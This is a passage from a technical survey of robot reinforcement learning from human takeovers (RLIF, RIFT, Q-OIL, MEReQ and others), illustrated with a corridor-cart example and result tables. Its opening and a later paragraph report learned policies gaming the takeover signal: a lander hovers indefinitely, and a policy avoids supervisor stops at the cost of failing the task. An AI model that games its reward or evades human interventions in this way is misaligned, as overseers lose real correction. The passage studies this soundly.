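The lander that learned to stay off the ground is the extreme case, since hovering avoids fast descents just as a gentle landing does. Repeated RLIF runs with this supervisor produced noticeably different behaviours, as one would expect if the objective leaves the choice open. If the supervisor also took over when the lander hovered for too long, hovering policies would no longer be optimal. That takeover rule would need a memory of how long the lander had been in the air, since every landing involves some time there. On Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, RLIF learned to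 bounce up and down while moving forward slowly.

If the face contains at least two sets of visits, no rule for choosing a policy from it can be right for every task. Pronovost and colleagues prove this by comparing the set that the rule picks with any other set in the face. The two must differ in how often the machine takes some action in some state. A reward of 1 for that action in that state, or −1 if the rule's choice includes it more often, makes the other set better. In the corridor, a rule that always turns at 4 cells is best under the original scoring, but if a parcel worth more than 0.10 lies 2 cells from the drop, turning at 2 cells is better.

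### Staying close to the prior policy

A learner therefore needs some other information about the task, and a robot that people have begun to supervise usually has some in its prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises departures from that policy. The learner's penalty at each step is the probability of a takeover plus ω times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and the prior policy's. This divergence is 0 when the two agree and grows as they differ more. As ω shrinks to zero, the method picks, among the policies that minimise takeovers, the one that solves the task with log π₀(a | s) as its reward, where π₀ is the prior policy, so actions that the prior policy favours receive a higher reward.

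In the corridor, this gives the prior policy's mix of runs with the takeover runs removed and the remaining shares scaled up. Suppose an early-turning prior policy turns at 4 cells in 60 per cent of runs, at 3 cells in 20 per cent, at 2 cells in 10 per cent and at 1 cell in 5 per cent, and falls in the other 5 per cent. It succeeds 92.1 per cent of the time. A late-turning policy, with shares of 5, 5, 10, 30 and 50 per cent in the same order, succeeds 39.9 per cent of the time. The table gives the success rates after training with a perfectly consistent supervisor.

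| δ | RLIF | RIFT, early-turning prior | RIFT, late-turning prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 0.15 | 96.0% | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | 96.9% | 79.8% |

The prior policy matters most when the supervisor is tolerant, and in that case a bad prior policy does worse than random choice. RIFT still performs much better than the late-turning policy itself.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that, for any positive ω, RIFT's expected rate of takeovers is lower than the prior policy's unless the prior policy already has the minimum. They prove a separate result for the task reward. If log π₀ is within e of the true reward for every action on the face, the learned policy's average loss of reward per step is at most 2e plus the logarithm of the number of actions. With two actions the logarithm is 0.69, so the limit is very loose if the reward per step is at most 1.

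The tests used the simulated emergency-stop supervisor from the delay experiment, without the delay. The researchers varied its value-gap threshold from strict to tolerant on the lander, Half Cheetah and a two-legged walker, with prior policies of different quality. RIFT did better than RLIF across these settings, with the largest difference when the supervisor was tolerant and the prior policy was good. Results were nearly the same for values of ω spanning one or two orders of magnitude.

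The lander's supervisor was also made unreliable. A miss rate of 0.8 means that the supervisor has an 80 per cent chance of not pressing the stop at each step where they should. A false-stop rate of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of at least one unjustified stop in a run of typical length.

| Error rate | RLIF with misses | RIFT with misses | RLIF with false stops | RIFT with false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
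| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 99% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 97% | 38% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 95% | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF results are too noisy to show a clear trend. RIFT tolerates misses better than false stops because a miss only weakens the penalty. If the supervisor misses 80 per cent of bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step is −0.2 instead of −1, which still discourages the learner from taking it. A false stop ends the run, so the learner never sees the states that would have followed. On a real machine, however, a miss can also cause a crash.

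The learner must also treat a stop as an interruption, not as the natural end of a run. Otherwise, it counts all later reward as lost. On the lander, that was enough to make the policy avoid stops and fail at the task, even when the researchers set the penalty to zero.

Pronovost and colleagues also built a case where RIFT should fail. They trained a prior policy from scratch on the takeover reward alone, so its only information about the task came from the takeovers. This policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed it because, as the corridor example shows, removing takeover runs from a policy that has none leaves it unchanged.

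In another test, the supervisor objected to descents as fast as the expert's, so no policy could both copy the expert and avoid stops. The RIFT landers learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and to circle round for a second attempt if the first failed. RIFT can therefore depart from its prior policy when the supervisor gives it a reason to. But when the supervisor objected only to horizontal movement, some RIFT landers crashed, because the takeovers did not penalise crashing.

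Pronovost and colleagues did not test RIFT with people, arguing that simulation suits their theory better because experimenters can't precisely control how people intervene. Their training runs lasted 2.5 million steps, which would take nearly three days of uninterrupted supervision at ten steps a second.

### A bonus for corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, learns from what the supervisor does after taking over. It keeps a reward for completing the task and adds a small bonus, 0.025 in most of their experiments, for every step under the supervisor's control. The bonus makes the learner try actions like the supervisor's. If those actions turn out to be poor, the task reward should eventually outweigh the bonus.

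A bonus like this can easily go wrong, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier steps. Suppose the corridor supervisor takes over at 3 cells and turns the cart. The turn is worth 0.98 for the task, and the bonus raises this to 1.005. An ordinary learner also assigns 1.005 to going straight at 4 cells, because that leads to the supervisor's turn, but only 1.00 to turning at 4 cells. The cart therefore learns to drive towards the drop because help is available there.

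Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, or critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone:

target for the task critic = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the present step, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

target for the optimistic critic = r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′).

The policy uses the optimistic critic to choose actions. At 3 cells, turning is worth 1.005 and going straight is worth 0.90. At 4 cells, going straight is worth 0.98 because the task critic doesn't include the bonus, so the cart turns there instead.

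The bonus fades without a preset schedule. If the supervisor has turned the cart at 3 cells 10 times and the cart has done so by itself 90 times, the average bonus for that turn is 0.0025. Q-OIL also trains the policy to imitate the corrections directly, with a small weight of about 0.1.

In a 20 × 20 grid with a noisy simulated supervisor, a learner with one critic gave high values to every state it had visited and got stuck. With two critics, the values rose towards the goal and the learner reached it. On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, Q-OIL's success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic got worse as the bonus increased. Teegavarapu and colleagues then varied the quality of the simulated corrections. With perfect corrections, most methods did well and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the worst corrections. These tests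 show that the two critics work as intended, but Teegavarapu and colleagues don't prove a limit on lost reward like the ones for RLIF.

### Why the two signs are compatible

RLIF penalises the machine's last step before a takeover, and Q-OIL rewards the supervisor's steps after it. In the corridor, when an instant supervisor takes over at 3 cells, going straight at 4 cells gets −1 and turning at 3 cells gets +0.025. A learner can use both signals without contradiction, because the penalty is a judgement about what the machine did and the bonus is a suggestion about what to try instead.

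The takeover penalty and the bonus for each step of human help conflict only if value propagation mixes them. The penalty has to propagate to earlier steps, because the mistake may have happened several steps before the takeover, while the bonus must affect only the step where it is given. In a single critic with γ = 1, a bonus of 0.025 per step would cancel a penalty of 1 after 40 steps of help, and a longer takeover would give the mistake a positive net reward.

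In the geometric picture, the penalty confines the policy to a face, and the bonus and the task reward help determine which point on that face it reaches. RIFT's prior policy also helps determine the point. The task reward can determine it alone if it is informative enough, and then takeovers mainly save time. RLIF was designed for tasks where nobody has written a reward, so a comparison in which Q-OIL also learns from a success signal doesn't isolate the effect of the sign.

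Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, used both signals on a real robot arm and removed them one at a time. Their method freezes a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and learns an adjustment to add to its actions. The learner is penalized 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05 for the last three steps before a takeover, in that order. Only the first two takeovers in a run are penalized, so the penalties add up to at most 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. The learner also imitates the person's corrections.

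| Version, on an easy peg-insertion task | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Without the penalty | 92% | 30 minutes, still not converged |
| Without imitating corrections | 20% | 30 minutes, still not converged |

On this task, the corrections mattered much more than the timing of the takeovers, although even a tiny penalty for takeovers made learning faster. A robot with accurate corrections and a clear success signal needs the timing less than the agents in Luo and colleagues' simulations, whose supervisors often gave bad corrections. The ablation covers only one task.

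### Results with human supervisors

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with one operator and a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance in six rounds (about 20 minutes) and succeeded in all 20 test attempts. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95 per cent success. The operator took over whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly, which would include hovering, so this gate was probably much more informative than the lander's.

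RLIF did worse in Teegavarapu and colleagues' ranking experiment, which had four participants. Training lasted 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other, too few for RLIF or HIL-SERL to learn the tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger made some progress but depended too heavily on imperfect corrections. The longer task took about 400 steps, compared with at most 50 in Luo and colleagues' physical runs, and this may have made it harder for RLIF to learn from a takeover penalty with no task reward.

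On a real robot arm, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, with one person supervising. Its success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. The researchers then used it to improve a large pretrained policy on two tasks for a two-armed robot. They compared it with the same reinforcement learning and imitation of corrections, but without the bonus.

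| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus | Steps under human control without the bonus | Steps under human control with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% of 30 attempts | 50% of 30 attempts | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a tube into a beaker | 30% of 10 attempts | 70% of 10 attempts | 23.8% | 10.7% |

This is the cleanest test of the bonus because both versions had the task reward and the corrections. The backpack difference is too large to be chance in the test attempts, but the coffee difference, 7 successes against 3, could be. Both results come from individual training runs supervised by a person, so differences in supervision could also have contributed.

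A method that lowers values before a takeover has also outperformed one that leaves them unchanged. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that compares the critic's ratings of the robot's action and the person's action at the takeover. If the critic rates the robot's action higher, the algorithm subtracts the difference from the values of the faulty stretch before the takeover, which a model of task progress locates. Training also moves the policy towards the person's action and away from its own. Over five real tasks, success averaged 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent.

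That rule assumes the person's action was better than the agent's, but in the Q-OIL recordings it often was not. When the critic is right and the person is wrong, the algorithm lowers the value it assigns to good behaviour.

The timing of a takeover is also an unreliable signal. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The same robot action can therefore precede a takeover in one run and not in another.

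The method gives a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and +10 for success, and learns the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average. It then samples several actions and takes the one whose worst outcomes are least bad. Its success rate was 22 per cent higher than RLIF's. Because the robot avoids even actions that only sometimes provoke a takeover, it probably becomes more cautious than its supervisors, but the +10 for finishing keeps it from becoming so cautious that it never tries.

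## What reward or constraint can be inferred from takeovers

The methods in the previous section produce a policy for one machine on one task. A learner that inferred the supervisor's rewards or forbidden states from the log could do more, such as work out where the cart should turn in a new corridor.

### Silence, takeovers and corrections as inequalities

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, assume that the supervisor regards some actions in some states as good enough, leaves the machine alone while it keeps to them, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. Their learner gives each action a score Q(s, a) and picks the action with the lowest, because this Q is a cost. With B as the limit of good enough, a log supplies three inequalities:

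- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the machine's steps that the supervisor let pass
- Q(s, a) > B for the machine's last steps before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a the supervisor took and every other action a′ in the same state

The learner can also mark the supervisor's first steps after a takeover as bad, since a good driver may be steering well somewhere the car should never have been.

Each inequality becomes a loss that is 0 when the inequality holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The losses are max(0, Q(s, a) − B), max(0, B − Q(s, a)) and the sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)). Training minimises the sum of the first two losses and λ times the third. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and λ to 1.

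Suppose the corridor learner's scores are 0.3 for going straight at 4 cells, −0.2 for going straight at 3 and 0.1 for turning at 3. The supervisor let the cart go straight at 4 cells, took over before it could go straight at 3, and turned it instead. The example counts going straight at 3 cells as the bad move. The losses are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Scores of −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 would reduce all three losses to 0.

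Giving every action a score of exactly 0 would also satisfy the losses, because they do not require any score to clear B by a margin. Adding a margin would rule out this solution. Multiplying all the scores by ten would satisfy the inequalities equally well, so the scores are not expected rewards and don't measure how much worse one action is than another.

After each round, the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. If the losses are convex, meaning that they have no false minima, at least one policy in the sequence comes close to the best that any fixed scoring could have achieved on all the rounds together. This guarantee also holds when the supervisor can only stop the machine. It holds when the learner trains on corrections alone too, but then it only ensures good imitation of the supervisor's recoveries. Spencer and colleagues give a counterexample in which a machine that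 goes left at one junction always reaches a second junction, where the supervisor takes over and goes left. A learner trained on corrections copies the second choice perfectly but has no data on the first, so it needs rescuing every time.

The researchers tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn from scratch. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, scoring each on boundary violations, curvature, distance to obstacles and distance to a planned path. It planned 15 steps ahead, about 3 metres, so they marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad.

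| Method | Expert's steps before collisions stopped | All steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never stopped, over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The learner trained only on corrections stopped colliding sooner, but it weaved because most of its data showed a person swerving out of trouble. The other learner had examples of smooth driving from the steps where the supervisor did not intervene. These results come from one corner and one supervisor, whom the researchers had trained to intervene consistently.

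In simulation, the learner did best with a moderately strict supervisor. A very strict one kept it from visiting varied states, and a very lax one gave it too little feedback. In a car-racing game, the simulated expert gave quite different scores to situations that looked alike. The learner improved quickly and then plateaued, as did a learner that used only corrections.

### A reward added to the one the robot already has

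A robot with a decent prior policy already does most of what its supervisor wants, so Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, infer only the difference:

supervisor's reward = prior reward + θ · f(s, a).

Here f is a list of features, such as which lane a car is in, and θ is the list of their unknown weights. The second term is called the residual reward.

Knowing the prior reward is unnecessary if the prior policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). In that case, α ln π(a | s) equals Q plus a term that is the same for every action, as in the MILE derivation. Suppose α is 1 and the cart's prior policy at 3 cells goes straight 90 per cent of the time and otherwise turns. It behaves as if going straight were worth ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.2 more than turning. If the residual reward adds 3 to the value of turning relative to going straight, the new policy turns 69 per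 cent of the time.

To find the weights θ, the algorithm compares the features of the supervisor's steps with those of the current policy over the same number of steps, and shifts the weights towards the supervisor's features. The comparison can be misleading because the policy's features come from complete simulated runs, while the supervisor's come only from the places where they took over. The corridor cart spends one step at each of 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells from the drop, an average distance of 2.5 cells. If a late supervisor always takes over at 1 cell, the comparison suggests that they like being near the drop.

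Chen and colleagues also count the early part of each stretch of robot control as if the supervisor had driven it. In the corridor, this adds the silent steps at 4, 3 and 2 cells, so the supervisor's average is also 2.5 and the false preference disappears. They included these steps to steady training once corrections become rare, not to remove the false preference.

The table shows how many steps of expert control each method needed before takeovers took up less than 5 per cent of the time. The last two columns cover methods that infer the whole reward, starting from either the prior policy or a random one.

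| Task | Residual reward | Residual reward without silent steps | Whole reward, from prior policy | Whole reward, from random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated expert | 2,252 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle pushing, simulated expert | 2,342 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway simulator, human expert | 654 | – | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle pushing on a real arm, human expert | 423 | – | 564 | 879 |

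The savings are large in the highway task and smaller in the bottle task. The human results come from three trials per method. In both tasks, the researchers told the person which preference to express, such as keeping to the right-hand lane, and the feature list included that preference. If a supervisor cared about something missing from the list, a method would attribute that preference to whichever listed feature correlated with it.

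MEReQ does not model when experts take over, and it does not infer the fixed rules that its simulated experts followed. One such rule was to take over when the robot's tool had been more than 3 centimetres above the table for five steps while the bottle was still far from its goal.

### A forbidden region from stops

A supervisor's stops alone can define a region to avoid. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person watches simulated runs and stops any that becomes unsafe. The algorithm measures the distance from each stopped state to the nearest other stopped state and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. With N stops and a permitted miss rate ε, it sets r to the distance at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The region to avoid is everything within r of a stopped state.

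Suppose a supervisor stops nine carts at 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.8 cells from the drop, and ε is 0.1. The position is 9, so r is the largest of the nine distances from each stop to its nearest neighbor, which is the 0.4 between 3.4 and 3.8. The region runs from 2.2 to 4.2 cells.

If future runs resemble the recorded ones, the next stop falls in the region with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the shape of the data. This guarantee covers stops rather than crashes. In the example, a cart that starts at 1 cell gets no warning because the supervisor never let one get that far. Feldman and colleagues note that the region also reflects how cautious the supervisor was. They suggest that when two people label the runs, each person's data should be used to build a region, which is then checked for how much of the other person's data it covers. If the coverage is poor, the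 two people disagree about what is unsafe, and the robot can avoid both regions.

In simulation, a drone's original controller hit obstacles in 52 per cent of flights. Forbidding it to plan through the region reduced this only to 32 per cent, because the drone then hit obstacle corners that the region didn't cover. A controller that flew normally until its plan entered the region, then steered back towards an earlier safe flight, crashed in 14 per cent. A computer had stopped the training runs at each collision, so the experiment tested how to use the region but not people's judgement.

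As with the turning robots described earlier, a region learned from a clumsy machine makes a more agile one too cautious. It also makes an even clumsier machine too cautious, because that machine adds its own stopping distance to the one already in the region. A region learned from a machine that can turn and stop almost instantly shrinks to the obstacle itself, so a clumsier machine can reuse it and work out its own stopping distance. Qadri and colleagues compare a learned region to a value function, which helps with the task at hand but transfers less easily than a reward.

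Methods that infer constraints usually need to know the task reward. Without it, the corridor supervisor's turn at 3 cells could mean either that 2 cells is forbidden or that turning early is rewarded. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises such methods for requiring researchers to separate the task from safety in advance, because people's judgements mix objectives that nobody has listed.

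### What a log can pin down

Earlier sections described supervisors who care more about losses, trust the machine or find taking over tiring. A simple gate combines these by opening when

weight × (1 − trust) × gap > effort.

The weight is how much a given loss matters to this supervisor. Dividing both sides gives

gap > effort / (weight × (1 − trust)).

The gap is a property of the corridor, and everything about the supervisor is in the number on the right, which we can call the cut-off. Two supervisors with the same cut-off take over at the same moments in every run, so no amount of logged data can distinguish them. If a supervisor doesn't take over at 4 cells but does at 3, the cut-off is between 0.02 and 0.08. Testing more corridors with different gaps would narrow this range but wouldn't separate the cut-off into its parts.

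| Supervisor | Weight | Trust | Effort | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leo | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Mia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The difference matters when the cart has to make a trade-off. Suppose a parcel worth 0.25 lies 2 cells from the drop, and fetching it and turning there adds a 10 per cent chance of a crash compared with turning at 4 cells. The trip gains 0.15 for Kim and Mia but loses 0.25 for Leo, because the crash risk counts five times as much for him.

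Takeovers reveal a little more if the supervisor's judgement varies randomly. With standard deviation σ, the chance of a takeover is Φ((weight × (1 − trust) × gap − effort)/σ). Takeover rates at several cells then give a steepness, weight × (1 − trust)/σ, and an offset, effort/σ. These two numbers are not enough to determine the four unknowns, which are weight, trust, effort and σ. Korkmaz and Bıyık infer more by also using the corrections, which reveal differences in Q if people choose by the softmax formula. This only works because MILE assumes that people are equally noisy in choosing an action and in deciding whether to take over.

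### Four readings of the same takeovers

Other explanations differ in more than the cut-off. Suppose four learners each infer a rule from the same log of many runs like the one above, using different models of takeovers. Each learner's cart then goes straight until its inferred rule requires a turn.

They are tested in two new corridors. The first has a wet floor and starts at 5 cells, where a turn always succeeds. The success rate falls to 96 per cent at 4 cells, 80 at 3, 55 at 2 and 25 at 1. The second starts at 4 cells and has the improved cart's success rates from the section on safety margins, which are 99 per cent at 3 cells, 97 at 2 and 90 at 1.

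| Reading | Inferred rule | Original corridor | Wet floor | Good grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | No single step may lose more than 0.05 | Turns at 3 cells (98%) | 4 cells (96%) | 2 cells (97%) |
| Stalled progress | Value may not fall by 0.02 or more in total | 4 cells (100%) | 5 cells (100%) | 3 cells (99%) |
| Safety margin | Never closer than 3 cells | 3 cells (98%) | 3 cells (80%) | 3 cells (99%) |
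| Trust of 0.5 | No single step may lose more than 0.025 | 3 cells (98%) | 5 cells (100%) | 2 cells (97%) |

The last rule is stricter than the first because a supervisor who thought the cart had an even chance of turning by itself was objecting to an expected loss of only half the gap. They would also object to a guaranteed loss of that size.

The margin learner makes the most serious mistake, crashing in one run in five on the wet floor, where 3 cells is no longer a safe distance. But when the floor has good grip, it would be right to stay at 3 cells if the supervisor wanted the space for a reason the scoring leaves out, such as people walking below the edge. The value-gap and trust learners would then both be wrong to drive on to 2 cells.

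On the wet floor, the value-gap learner accepts a 4 per cent chance of a crash. Supervisors who had trusted the original cart would object to that risk if they knew the cart would go straight. The trust learner is too cautious for supervisors who never trusted the cart, turning a cell earlier than they require. The progress learner is safest here, but it would never fetch a parcel from 2 cells, even for a supervisor who would allow it.

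### When the model of the supervisor is slightly wrong

Any model of a supervisor will be wrong to some extent, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small model errors can cause large reward errors, but that under certain assumptions the reward error stays small when the model error is small.

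In any task with continuous actions, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen with real people.

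The good news is a bound on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again as the parameter keeps rising. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2, and cutting the divergence to 0.005 halves that limit. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the curvature condition. But in grid worlds and a lander game, small divergences did not lead to large reward errors, including with a bias derived from real people's demonstrations.

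If the learner knows the gaps and infers the supervisor's weight, the probit gate in MILE satisfies the condition over any bounded range of weights, because ln Φ(x) is strictly concave. The gate in RLIF does not, because its takeover probability jumps from 5 to 95 per cent at the threshold.

Even with a smooth gate, the bound is useful only if the model closely matches the person's behaviour. With the MILE numbers for the corridor, the model predicts a takeover at 3 cells with probability 0.83. If the real supervisor takes over 78 per cent of the time, the divergence in that state is 0.008. If they believe that the cart will probably turn by itself, they take over about 0.5 per cent of the time and the divergence is 1.7, about 200 times as large. Errors in modelling trust, delay and patience usually produce divergences of about this larger size.

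Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true, and that the distance between two sets of reward numbers is a poor guide to behaviour. Doubling a reward, for example, changes its numbers a lot but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, about 0.7 when the rewards are unrelated, and 1 when the rankings are opposite.

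By this measure, a standard model that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake. The reason is potential shaping, a transformation that assigns every state a number F(s) and adds γF(next state) − F(this state) to the reward of each step. Over a run, the additions cancel except for a constant, so the best behaviour stays the same. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.98 but the supervisor discounts at 0.99. The learner can't distinguish a reward from the same reward with 0.98 F(next state) − F(this state) added. Under the supervisor's real discount factor, the additions leave a penalty of 0.01 × F(next state) at each step. Entering a cell where F is 1,000 would then carry a penalty of 10, in a corridor where a successful turn is worth 1.

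Skalse and Abate prove the same for a slightly wrong model of how the machine moves, which is Eli's mistake about the cart's steering. A wrong value for how reliably people pick the better action does no harm, though, because it only rescales the reward. In the takeover gate, this holds only if the learner also fits the effort, because rescaling the reward moves the cut-off when a researcher has fixed the effort by hand.

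They also show that, for the common models in which people choose better actions more often, small errors stay small if and only if the supervisor behaves exactly as the assumed model would for some nearby reward. Faye, who counts crashes double, can meet this condition in a corridor where crashes are the only loss, because her takeovers match those of someone with a lower threshold. A supervisor who loses patience can't meet it under a memoryless model, because no reward makes such a model behave differently on two visits to the same state.

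These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Restricting the reward to a few features may avoid the problem. For example, a learner that fits only a crash weight and a parcel weight cannot add a penalty of 10 to one cell. But the supervisor's real reward must then be one that those features can express.

A learner can also be wrong about the supervisor's options, such as whether they had a steering wheel or only a stop button. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on learners that assume the wrong set of options, and reports that the consequences can be catastrophic.

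### Experiments that separate the readings

Simply moving the supervisor to new corridors would distinguish the margin reading from the other three, but not those three from one another. A margin supervisor would still take over at 3 cells both on the wet floor and with good grip, whereas the supervisors assumed by the other three readings would all take over at 4 cells on the wet floor and at 2 cells with good grip.

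Starting some runs at 3 cells in the original corridor can show whether a supervisor judges progress or the next step. A supervisor who judges the next step takes over immediately, while one who judges progress has not yet seen a decline and waits until 2 cells.

Raising the stakes, for instance by loading the cart with glass instead of plastic, changes the weight. Doubling the weight halves the cut-off regardless of the supervisor's trust and effort, so this test can reveal a fixed margin but can't separate the parts of the cut-off. The same is true of a lever that halves the effort. Separating the parts requires a change of known size or a condition in which one part is known.

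The table shows how this would work for a supervisor with a weight of 2, trust of 0.6 and effort of 0.04, in a corridor with cells short enough to measure the cut-off precisely.

| Condition | Measured cut-off | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervision | 0.05 | Only the ratio |
| Each takeover costs the supervisor an extra 0.04 | 0.10 | weight × (1 − trust) = 0.04/(0.10 − 0.05) = 0.8, so effort = 0.04 |
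| A screen shows that the cart will go straight | 0.02 | 1 − trust = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so weight = 0.8/0.4 = 2 |

In the last condition, the supervisor knows what the cart will do, so trust is 0. The calculation assumes that the screen affects only trust, but a vivid picture of the cart going over the edge might also make the crash seem worse. Researchers could instead vary how often the cart turns by itself and ask the supervisor how likely a turn is before each decision. This would measure trust directly but would interrupt the supervisor.

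Asking drivers why they took over takes less effort, and drivers in Schwager and colleagues' study gave their reasons on real roads. A spoken reason can distinguish impatience from fear of a crash, which the log can't. It is less useful for estimating numbers such as the weight, since people probably can't say how many times worse they consider a crash than its cost.

Recording the supervisor's gaze helps the learner decide which steps without a takeover to ignore. In the original corridor, the only reason to believe that the cut-off is at least 0.02 is that the supervisor didn't take over at 4 cells. If they were looking at a phone until the cart reached 3 cells, the learner should ignore that step, and the cut-off could be anything below 0.08, including 0. Gaze can't confirm that the supervisor was paying attention at the other steps, because they may look at the cart without thinking about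 it.

### Learning without a model of the gate

A learner can avoid many of these questions by inferring less from takeovers. Imitating the corrections requires no theory of why they happened. The region of Feldman and colleagues doesn't require one either, though it assumes that future runs resemble past ones. RIFT, the method of Pronovost and colleagues, uses the same mathematics as MEReQ to adjust a prior policy whose reward is unknown, but it lists no features and sets the residual reward to a penalty of 1 for each takeover.

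Such methods can't misread the supervisor's motives, but they do copy the supervisor's mistakes. If Eli takes over at 3 cells because he underrates the cart, they all teach the cart to turn there or earlier. They also transfer poorly to the wet corridor, where a region around 3 cells would be in the wrong place and RIFT would need new takeovers to adapt to the changed floor.

Whether this matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone and using it to find out what they want. For imitation, a wrong reward is harmless if it produces the right behaviour. A company with fifty identical carts in identical corridors needs only imitation, and a method that assumes little about the gate is the safer choice. The company can check the result by counting crashes and takeovers.

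If the carts are going somewhere new, the company has to choose an interpretation of the takeovers. The corridor table suggests a way to hedge: run several learners and have the cart follow the most cautious one wherever they disagree. On the wet floor, the cart would turn at 5 cells, which loses nothing. In a corridor with a parcel near the drop, it would leave the parcel until someone has asked the supervisor.
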